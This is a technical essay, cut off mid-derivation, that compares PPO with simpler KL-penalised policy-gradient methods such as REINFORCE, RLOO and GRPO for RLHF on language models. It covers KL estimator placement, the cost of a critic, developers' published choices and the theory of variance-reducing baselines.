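# PPO or a simpler KL-penalised policy gradient for language-model RLHF: variance, baselines and the cost of a critic

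## The training objective and the two algorithms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Training on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents. RLHF later moves the model towards answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

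Many early RLHF projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third step. OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO uses a second trained network and a rule that limits each update. A much shorter algorithm, a policy gradient with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, optimizes the same objective without either.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, for example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the policy, the model being trained. In the style tasks, each prompt was a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a book, and each response was the next 24 tokens. Human labellers read four responses to a prompt and picked the best. The team fitted a reward model to these choices. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses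 that labellers would probably pick. The team also kept a fixed copy of the starting model as a reference model, to measure how far the policy drifted from it.

### The objective

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The objective to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

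where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses that the policy itself generates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. The penalty also acts as an entropy bonus, which preserves variety in the output. In the style tasks it was part of the task definition, since labellers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty for coherence.

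For each prompt, the objective's optimal policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses. If there were only two responses, equally likely under the reference model and with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy would give the better one a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.2. Nobody can compute this policy for real text because there are far too many possible responses, so training has to approach it by sampling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the KL-regularised objective. The simple policy gradient is another, so comparing the two means comparing their noise, bias and resource use in approaching the same policy.

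### The policy gradient

Gradient ascent on $J$ needs the derivative of an average over sampled text, and nobody can differentiate through the act of sampling a token. The log-derivative identity, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gets round this. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out for brevity,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

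The right-hand side is again an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of samples estimates it without bias. The reward enters only as a number, so it need not be differentiable. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum $\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, and automatic differentiation handles each term. Lambert gives the derivation for the general case, in which an environment responds to each action. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient.

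This estimator is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each update raises the log-probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward. Such estimates are noisy, and Williams's version already subtracted an offset from the reward, now called a baseline. A baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient alone, because probabilities sum to one:

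$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The same fact settles how to treat the KL penalty. The penalty differs from an ordinary reward in that it contains $\pi_\theta$, so changing the parameters changes both which responses appear and what each one costs. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

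$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-\beta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The second sum is zero, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts a proof about vanishing gradients from the same expression. In practice, the expression lets an implementation subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward, treat the result as a constant, and apply plain REINFORCE. The gradient estimate is unbiased if the samples come from the current policy. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is 0.69, and at β = 0.1 the response's reward falls by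 0.07. The reward rises slightly for a response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

### Penalties placed in the loss

Some algorithms put an estimate of the KL divergence straight into the loss function and differentiate it there. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on updates but replaces the second network with a comparison among several responses to one prompt. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain what goes wrong. For an unbiased estimate $k(y)$ of the divergence, the full gradient has two parts:

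$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Differentiating the loss produces only the first part. For the plain log-ratio, $k_1=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, that part averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference model. GRPO uses a lower-variance estimate, $k_3=u-1-\log u$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Its per-sample derivative averages to the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. This still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but combined with a reward it leads to a different optimum. Half the squared log-ratio, $k_2$, is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its per-sample derivative averages to the correct gradient.

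An early token affects which later tokens appear, and therefore the KL penalties on them. A loss that sums separate token-level penalties omits this effect, even when each token's own gradient is correct. Putting the penalty in the reward includes the effect, because penalties on later tokens then count towards the return of earlier ones.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used a leave-one-out baseline throughout, five responses per prompt, and β values from 0.05 to 1.

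| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased: reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

The correct arrangement scored higher than the other stable one. At β = 0.05 its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama the figures were 16% and 4%. Tang and Munos found less difference. With an 8B Llama model and β = 0.001, putting $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward as the correct gradient for a given amount of drift. They suspect that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of the divergence to agree.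 When they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, where the two start far apart, training with $k_3$ made little progress. Both groups trained against checkable answers, so the size of the effect under a learned preference reward is less certain. Still, anyone comparing GRPO with a REINFORCE variant should check where each places the penalty before attributing a difference to anything else.

The log-ratio of the sampled token is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position would be less noisy, but *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that this takes a lot of memory. The same paper reports that the AlpacaFarm implementation sets negative estimates to zero, which lowers the variance but introduces bias. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language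 Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator from the divergence between next-token distributions.

### The simple KL-penalised policy gradient

With the penalty in the reward, the whole algorithm is a loop of five steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every complete response with the reward model.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, and subtract β times the difference from the score.
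4. Subtract a baseline, such as the mean penalised reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The remainder is the response's advantage.
5. Multiply each advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability, average over the batch, take one optimiser step, and start again with fresh samples.

Step 4 uses the baseline from REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). If four responses to a prompt have penalised rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.8, while the last has a baseline of 0.8 and an advantage of −0.8. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient stays unbiased. A running average of past rewards also works and needs only one response per prompt.

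Three models are in use: the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Only the policy trains.

### One iteration of PPO

PPO began as an answer to waste. A plain policy gradient uses each batch for one update and throws it away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several updates from each batch, and reported that repeating the plain update on the same data often changes the policy destructively. Their remedy works with the probability ratio

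$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it generated the batch. For a token with estimated advantage $A_t$, the objective is

$$\begin{cases}A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\;1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t\ge 0,\\[2pt] A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\;1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t<0,\end{cases}$$

with ε typically 0.2. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has left the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours. The advantages come from a critic, a trained network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. For a language model, one iteration runs as follows.

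1. Sample responses from the current policy and store the log-probability of every token. These stored values define $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score each complete response with the reward model.
3. Charge the KL penalty token by token. Token $t$ receives a reward of $-\beta\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for its own log-ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.
4. Query the critic at every token for the return it expects from there to the end, net of later KL charges.
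5. Compute an advantage for every token from the rewards and the critic's predictions, usually by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), whose parameter λ sets how far the result relies on the critic.
6. Split the batch into minibatches and take several gradient steps on the clipped objective.
7. Refit the critic by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns, then discard the batch.

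Most implementations interleave the last two steps, computing a policy loss and a critic loss for each minibatch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch with one minibatch per pass, so they updated the policy four times per batch. Their style runs used two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. The simple algorithm would have made about 1,950 updates from the same responses. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common.

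At the first of those steps the policy has not yet changed, so every ratio equals 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain one. PPO with a single gradient step per batch is therefore an ordinary policy gradient with a critic as its baseline. From the second gradient step on, clipping starts to matter and the KL gradient is no longer exact. The KL penalties in step 3 describe the policy that generated the text, as the formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows, and they stay fixed while the policy changes. Shah and colleagues note that none of the KL placements they studied gives an unbiased gradient once the samples come from an older policy.

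PPO loads four models, each of which may be a large language model. The policy and the critic train, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. The critic can share most of its network with the policy, and Schulman and colleagues give a combined loss for that case, but Lambert describes the critic in RLHF as an additional copy of the model.

### Tokens or whole responses as actions

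The two loops treat text generation as different decision problems. PPO with a critic treats each token as an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far. RLOO treats the whole response as one action with one reward, a one-step problem called a bandit, and gives every token of a response the same advantage.

Since the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, applying one advantage to all tokens gives exactly the same gradient as treating the whole response as one action. A token cannot affect the KL penalties from earlier tokens, so an implementation may drop those penalties from its return. Tang and Munos note that this removes nearly half the terms of the KL gradient and lowers its variance, without a critic. The reward model's score comes only at the end of the response and doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. To give tokens different shares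 of the score, PPO relies on the critic's predictions at intermediate points. In Lambert's example, each token of a good four-token response receives an advantage of 1 when the response is treated as a whole, while with a critic the tokens receive 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. Whether these differences are informative depends on the critic's accuracy.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1. RLHF implementations almost always set γ = 1. According to Lambert, this is because the score applies to the whole response, so discounting would reduce the credit given to early tokens for no principled reason. He thinks discounting may return for agents, whose tool calls and web searches are separate decisions with their own consequences.

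GRPO combines the response-level and token-level views. It computes one advantage per response, but clips token by token and adds a token-level KL term to the loss. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) take the token-level view further. They regard PPO's handling of the KL constraint as ad hoc and derive a method that learns the value of each possible next token with the constraint built in. The method is equivalent, in a specific sense, to a version of PPO. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, it optimised the objective about as well as PPO, although language-model judges preferred its responses more often. The similar optimisation results fit the derivation above, in which putting the penalty in the reward loses no accuracy on fresh samples.

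### Two distances

PPO for language models limits the policy's movement in two ways, which descriptions of RLHF often conflate. The KL penalty is part of the objective and penalises distance from the reference model, which normally stays fixed for the whole run. Changing its coefficient β changes which policy is best. Clipping limits the size of the steps away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the current batch, without changing the objective. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated at every iteration.

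Clipping and the KL penalty cannot replace each other. Clipping alone would let the policy keep moving away from the reference model as long as this raised the reward model's score. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises to the edge of the interval in each of ten successive batches ends up about six times as likely as at the start, since $1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$. A KL penalty alone discourages distant policies but does not prevent one oversized step.

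Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with a coefficient called β, which adds to the confusion. Their penalty measured the distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ rather than from the reference model, and they tested it as an alternative to clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the penalty's best setting averaged 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. Both teams also adjusted β during training. Schulman and colleagues halved or doubled it when the size of the step from the old policy was too far from a target. Ziegler and colleagues, in some of their experiments, changed it by at most 2% at a time to keep the total drift from the reference model at a chosen level.

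The simple KL-penalised policy gradient doesn't need PPO's limit on how far the policy can move from the one that generated the text, because it takes only one step on fresh samples and the two policies are the same. Large training systems, however, often generate text on some machines while others update the model, so the samples come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained a 4B model on arithmetic puzzles with high levels of this asynchrony. Training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, at a β of only 0.005.

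## What developers chose and the reasons they gave

Researchers had used PPO on games and simulated robots for about two years before OpenAI applied it to human preferences about text. The developers' papers record whether they used PPO or something simpler, but most explain the choice in only a sentence or two, and the earliest give almost no reason for it.

### OpenAI's three papers

Ziegler and colleagues combined existing techniques in their 2019 method. The practice of asking people to pick the best of several outputs came from Paul Christiano's earlier work on simulated environments. The KL penalty came from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had applied reinforcement learning to music and dialogue. For the optimiser, Ziegler's team used PPO2, a version of PPO in OpenAI's Baselines code library. They set the discount factor, batch size, learning rate and number of passes over each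 batch, and left the other parameters at their defaults. They don't explain in their description of the method why they preferred PPO to another policy gradient.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They kept PPO but used a critic that shared no parameters with the policy, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They tested this risk separately. They started the critic from the reward model's parameters, and made the policy, critic and reward model the same size. The separate critic accounts for much of the memory use that later developers complained about, because it is a second large model with its own gradients and optimiser state. A critic that shares the policy's network adds little more than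 an output layer.

OpenAI's next models, InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduce their use of PPO with the words "Once again following Stiennon et al." The team knew the algorithm well, since John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, was a co-author. They say more about the critic, which they again started from the reward model. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so the largest InstructGPT model had a critic about one twenty-ninth of its size. They did this partly to save compute and partly because they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic.

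Ouyang and colleagues trace human-feedback training to simple simulated robots and Atari games, which were also test problems for PPO. In these problems, an agent acts many times and often collects rewards along the way. The task in their paper was a bandit problem, with one response and one score for each customer's prompt. A policy gradient without a critic would also have fitted this task, but they do not discuss that option.

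InstructGPT's results gave other developers a good reason to copy its training method. Human labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. The comparison models were GPT-3 with and without a helpful prompt, models fine-tuned on demonstrations, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. None of them was trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The results are strong evidence for training on human feedback and show that PPO can be used for it, but they don't show that PPO was better than a simpler method.

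By early 2024 many researchers treated PPO as the default. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper about reward models, calls it the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, citing Stiennon and Ouyang. *HRLAIF* (2024), which used GPT models to label preferences for a Chinese-language assistant, chose "the popular PPO algorithm" because it seemed to have a higher performance ceiling than best-of-N, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. That is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to filtering, but it doesn't bear on the choice between PPO and REINFORCE, since both train the policy on the reward.

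### Google's early use of REINFORCE

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) used REINFORCE with a baseline in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, their study of whether preference labels from a language model could replace labels from people. They acknowledge that many recent projects used PPO, but say they chose their method because it was "simpler yet still effective for the problem at hand".

Their algorithm was less simple than the name suggests. The baseline was a learned value function $V_\psi$ with its own parameters, and for each token the policy loss was

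$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big(R-V_\psi(x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $R$ is the score of the finished response. The team fitted $V_\psi$ to $R$ at every token, and started both the policy and the critic from the same fine-tuned model. They had removed the probability ratio and clipping. They had also removed bootstrapping, the use of the critic's later predictions in place of the reward actually obtained, since $R$ is always the observed score. The critic stayed, and with it the cost of a second trained model. Their objective multiplied the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, with β = 0.05, which is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.053 in the usual form.

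Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to those from the supervised starting model 73% of the time, and they preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 71% of the time. A policy gradient without clipping can therefore produce a clear improvement, at least for the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. However, the researchers used REINFORCE for all their reinforcement-learning runs, so the word "effective" is based on a comparison with the supervised model, and the results don't show how PPO would have done.

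It is less clear which algorithm Google used to train its Gemma models, released in February 2024. In a newsletter post the day after the release, which Personal Learnings reproduces, Lambert (2024) listed REINFORCE and an InstructGPT-style KL penalty among the training details. The audio edition, Interconnects' *Google ships it*, spends about two minutes explaining REINFORCE, which suggests that the algorithm had become unfamiliar to people who followed RLHF. *Gemma* (2024), in a version of Google's report that covers the later Gemma 1.1 models, doesn't name the algorithm. It says that the policy optimised a reward function fitted to human preferences "using a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", and gives no reason for the choice. The evidence that Gemma was an early user of REINFORCE is therefore Lambert's account, and it is unclear whether Google's version had a learned critic like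 the one in Lee and colleagues' work.

### DeepSeek and the group baseline

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the critic itself the issue. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and its group baseline. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to one question, the answer with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* justifies estimating the baseline from group scores as "significantly reducing training resources" compared with PPO.

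*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the company's reasoning model, makes a fuller case. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds considerable memory and computation. The DeepSeek team did publish a comparison, on mathematics problems, in which PPO did considerably worse with its usual setting of λ. They concede that PPO can match GRPO with suitable tuning, but call GRPO "a more practical alternative", especially for large models and limited resources. A developer with a larger budget or a well-tuned implementation might therefore still choose PPO. The comparison also raises doubts about Ziegler and colleagues' reliance on default settings, since settings inherited from other problems may be poor ones for text.

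Other writers have since added to the case against a critic. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) argues that a critic is hard to train because the reward typically arrives only at the last token. In his book on RLHF, Lambert says that research has not yet established good practice for building a value function out of a language model. His objection is weaker than it may seem, because better training methods could remove it.

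*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, estimates that GRPO saves close to half the memory of a training run and says it also avoids the critic's failure modes. The estimate assumes a critic as large as the policy. The largest InstructGPT model had a much smaller critic, so it would have saved far less. The guide assumes the additional answers require almost no extra compute because developers were already generating several per prompt. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than earlier RLHF did, so the memory saving may be partly offset by more compute spent on generation.

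The group baseline spread quickly. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite models from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi team, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax as trained without a value network. They attribute the change to two arguments, that a critic takes a lot of memory and compute to hold and train, and that its estimates are too unreliable to justify using one. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that critic-free policy gradients dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods learn from complete returns rather than from a critic's intermediate predictions. They present the neglected methods as candidates for research, but don't claim that all of them are worth pursuing.

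Developers who dropped the critic usually did not adopt the simple KL-penalised policy gradient. GRPO drops the critic but keeps PPO's clipping, so its popularity is evidence of what developers think about critics, but little evidence of their views on clipping.

### Critics return for agents

A group baseline needs several attempts from the same starting point. *Reinforcement Learning* pointed out in 2024 that this is easy for question answering, where a developer can send the prompt again, but much harder for tasks with many turns, because the environment must return to its initial state. A coding agent changes the machine it works on when it edits files and runs programs, and a live service may be impossible to reset.

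*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with using group baselines to train agents. Agents' episodes vary greatly in length, so the paper's training system updates the policy as episodes finish instead of waiting for a full batch. With a group baseline, no episode can be used until the slowest in its group has finished. If seven coding attempts take ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the seven go unused for nearly two hours, and by then the policy that produced them has changed. Hou and colleagues also note that complex environments often supply only one episode per prompt.

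SAO's developers chose to train on one episode per prompt. Without other episodes for the same prompt to compare against, the gradient becomes very noisy, so they brought back the critic to reduce the noise. They accept the argument behind GRPO that a critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Unlike PPO, SAO discards tokens whose probability ratio falls above or below a set interval. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open 2026 production model with 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for any one token, used SAO in its agent training. The paper's main comparisons, in which SAO scored above GRPO, used a 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't establish that the advantage carried over to the much larger GLM-5.2.

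Li and colleagues describe other groups, including ByteDance's Seed team, that are also trying to repair the critic for long reasoning. These groups train the critic in advance, have it generate text before it judges, or rely on it only as far as its predictions have proved accurate. In Li and colleagues' own PPO runs, training failed when they made between 2 and 16 updates per batch, and became stable when they made one. They conclude that the failures blamed on the critic came from the update rule. If they are right, developers can keep a critic, but only by giving up the reuse of samples that PPO was designed to allow.

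### What adoption can and cannot establish

An algorithm's popularity among developers is a poor guide to its quality, because their decisions were not independent. Ouyang et al. followed Stiennon et al., who had followed Ziegler et al., and later papers cited this work as proof that PPO was standard. GRPO has spread in a similar way since DeepSeek's success with it. The tasks also changed along with the algorithms. In the three PPO papers, OpenAI trained models on human preferences about style, summaries and responses to instructions. DeepSeek first used GRPO for mathematics, and Hou et al. trained agents. Even if every developer chose correctly, their choices would not show whether an algorithm is better in general or only suits a particular kind of reward or length of response.

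Developers also rarely publish the comparison behind a choice. *DeepSeek-R1* is an exception, though its team had designed one of the two algorithms. A company may keep PPO because its engineers have already debugged it, or drop the critic because its machines are short of memory, and never report either decision in a paper. The public does not know which algorithm many closed models use, so the published record mostly covers open models and companies that had a new method to announce.

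The papers do leave behind a set of claims that theory and experiment can check.

| Claim | Where it appears | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A critic makes the gradient much less noisy | Hou and colleagues | The variance left by a critic and by a baseline from sampled rewards, for the same number of responses |
| A critic gives each token its proper share of the credit | *Reinforcement Learning*, which faults GRPO for lacking this | The accuracy of the critic's predictions part-way through a response |
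| Clipping makes it safe to reuse samples | Schulman and colleagues' original case for PPO | Runs with and without clipping, at the same number of updates per batch |
| PPO is a robust default | Its standing in *DMoERM* and similar work | Results across several tasks when each algorithm gets the same effort in tuning |
| A critic costs too much | *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* | Memory and total computing time to reach the same score, including the cost of extra responses |
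| A critic is too unreliable | The case against critics that Li and colleagues dispute | The share of the variation in returns that its predictions explain, and whether better critics produce better policies |

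## Theory: how a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient

Hou and colleagues reintroduced the critic for training agents because the gradient from a single episode per prompt was too noisy. A critic reduces this noise by acting as a baseline, as do the averages of sampled rewards in RLOO and GRPO. We can calculate how much noise each baseline removes, and how inaccurate a critic can be before an average reduces the noise more.

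### Which baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged

A constant baseline drops out of the expected gradient because probabilities sum to one. A critic supplies a different number at every token, so the argument needs one more step. Write $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, which statisticians call the score. Let $b_t$ be a baseline that is independent of $y_t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Averaging first over $y_t$ and then over everything before it gives

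$$\mathbb{E}[b_t s_t]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}[b_t\mid x,y_{<t}]\;\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid x,y_{<t}]\Big],$$

and the second factor is always zero, since the probabilities of the possible next tokens also sum to one.

Therefore, if $R$ is the reward of the whole response, $\sum_t(R-b_t)s_t$ has the same expectation as $R\sum_t s_t$, however good or bad the baselines are.

A baseline can use the prompt, the tokens so far, rewards from past batches, or the rewards of other responses to the same prompt without biasing the gradient. It can also use information hidden from the policy, as long as that information is independent of the current action given the state. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, for example, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave their critic the reference solution to each mathematics problem. A baseline that depends on the sampled token or on what came after it can bias the gradient.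 If the baseline equals the response's own reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient. Refitting a critic on a response before using it to judge that response would be a milder form of the same mistake, which PPO avoids by computing the advantages before it updates the critic.

Researchers took some time to agree that baselines do not bias the gradient. Weaver and Tao (2013) recount this history in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2001 conference paper that went online in 2013. Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984 without proving that it was a good choice. Williams showed that baselines add no bias but found no reason to prefer one to another. In 1998 Marbach and Tsitsiklis still held that any baseline other than the average reward would bias the gradient, by an amount proportional to its distance from the average.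 Weaver and Tao point out that the constant of proportionality is zero, so baselines differ only in their effect on variance.

### The baseline with the least variance

Let $S=\sum_t s_t$ be the score of a whole response, and measure the variance of the gradient estimate $(R-b)S$ by its expected squared distance from its mean. For one prompt and a constant $b$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big]-\|\nabla J\|^2.$$

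The last term does not depend on $b$, and the first is a quadratic in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best constant,

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average of the rewards in which responses with large scores count for more, because an error in the baseline is multiplied by the score. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) repeats the derivation for language models and credits the formula to Weaver and Tao. Expanding the quadratic around its minimum shows the price of any other choice:

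$$\mathrm{Var}(b)=\mathrm{Var}(b^*)+(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big].$$

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for baselines that vary with the state, where the excess variance is again a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline. Their longer journal version (2004) treats both baselines and actor-critic methods as control variates, a standard tool for estimating averages by sampling. A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that is correlated with the estimate, so subtracting it removes some of the noise.

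The value function $V(x)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]$ is the unweighted average reward. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), it equals $b^*$ when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared score. Weaver and Tao also support the plain average, but for an agent that acts indefinitely. They proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In a three-state test problem, the best constant rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at γ = 0.4 to nearly all of it at γ = 0.99. Their theorem does not cover a task with one action and one reward, which is how RLOO treats a response.

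In such a task the value function can be a poor baseline. Dayan showed in 1990 that, with two actions, the best baseline averages the two rewards with their probabilities swapped. Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of a good action with reward 1 over a bad action with reward 0, and picks the good action 90% of the time. The expected reward is 0.9, but the best baseline is 0.1. The score is 0.1 for the good action and −0.9 for the bad one, so the bad action has 81 times the squared score and dominates the weighted average that gives the best baseline, even though it is rare. With a baseline of 0.1, both actions produce a gradient of exactly 0.09 and the variance is zero. The variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the expected reward as baseline, so here the value function is much worse than no baseline.

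A language model can usually succeed or fail at a prompt in many different ways. The size of a response's score then depends on how many uncertain tokens the response contains, which is less closely related to the reward, so $V$ should lie closer to $b^*$. $V$ is also easier to estimate, because it requires only rewards, while $b^*$ requires the norm of a separate gradient for every response. Substituting $V$ for $b^*$ is riskiest when the policy is nearly certain of one good answer, because this resembles Dayan's case.

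### Two prompts worked through

Consider two equally frequent prompts, an easy one that the policy answers correctly 90% of the time and a hard one that it answers correctly 10% of the time. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean squared advantage, $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$, is easy to compute for any baseline. It tracks the variance of the gradient on one assumption, that the squared advantage is uncorrelated with the squared score across prompts and responses. In that case

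$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big],$$

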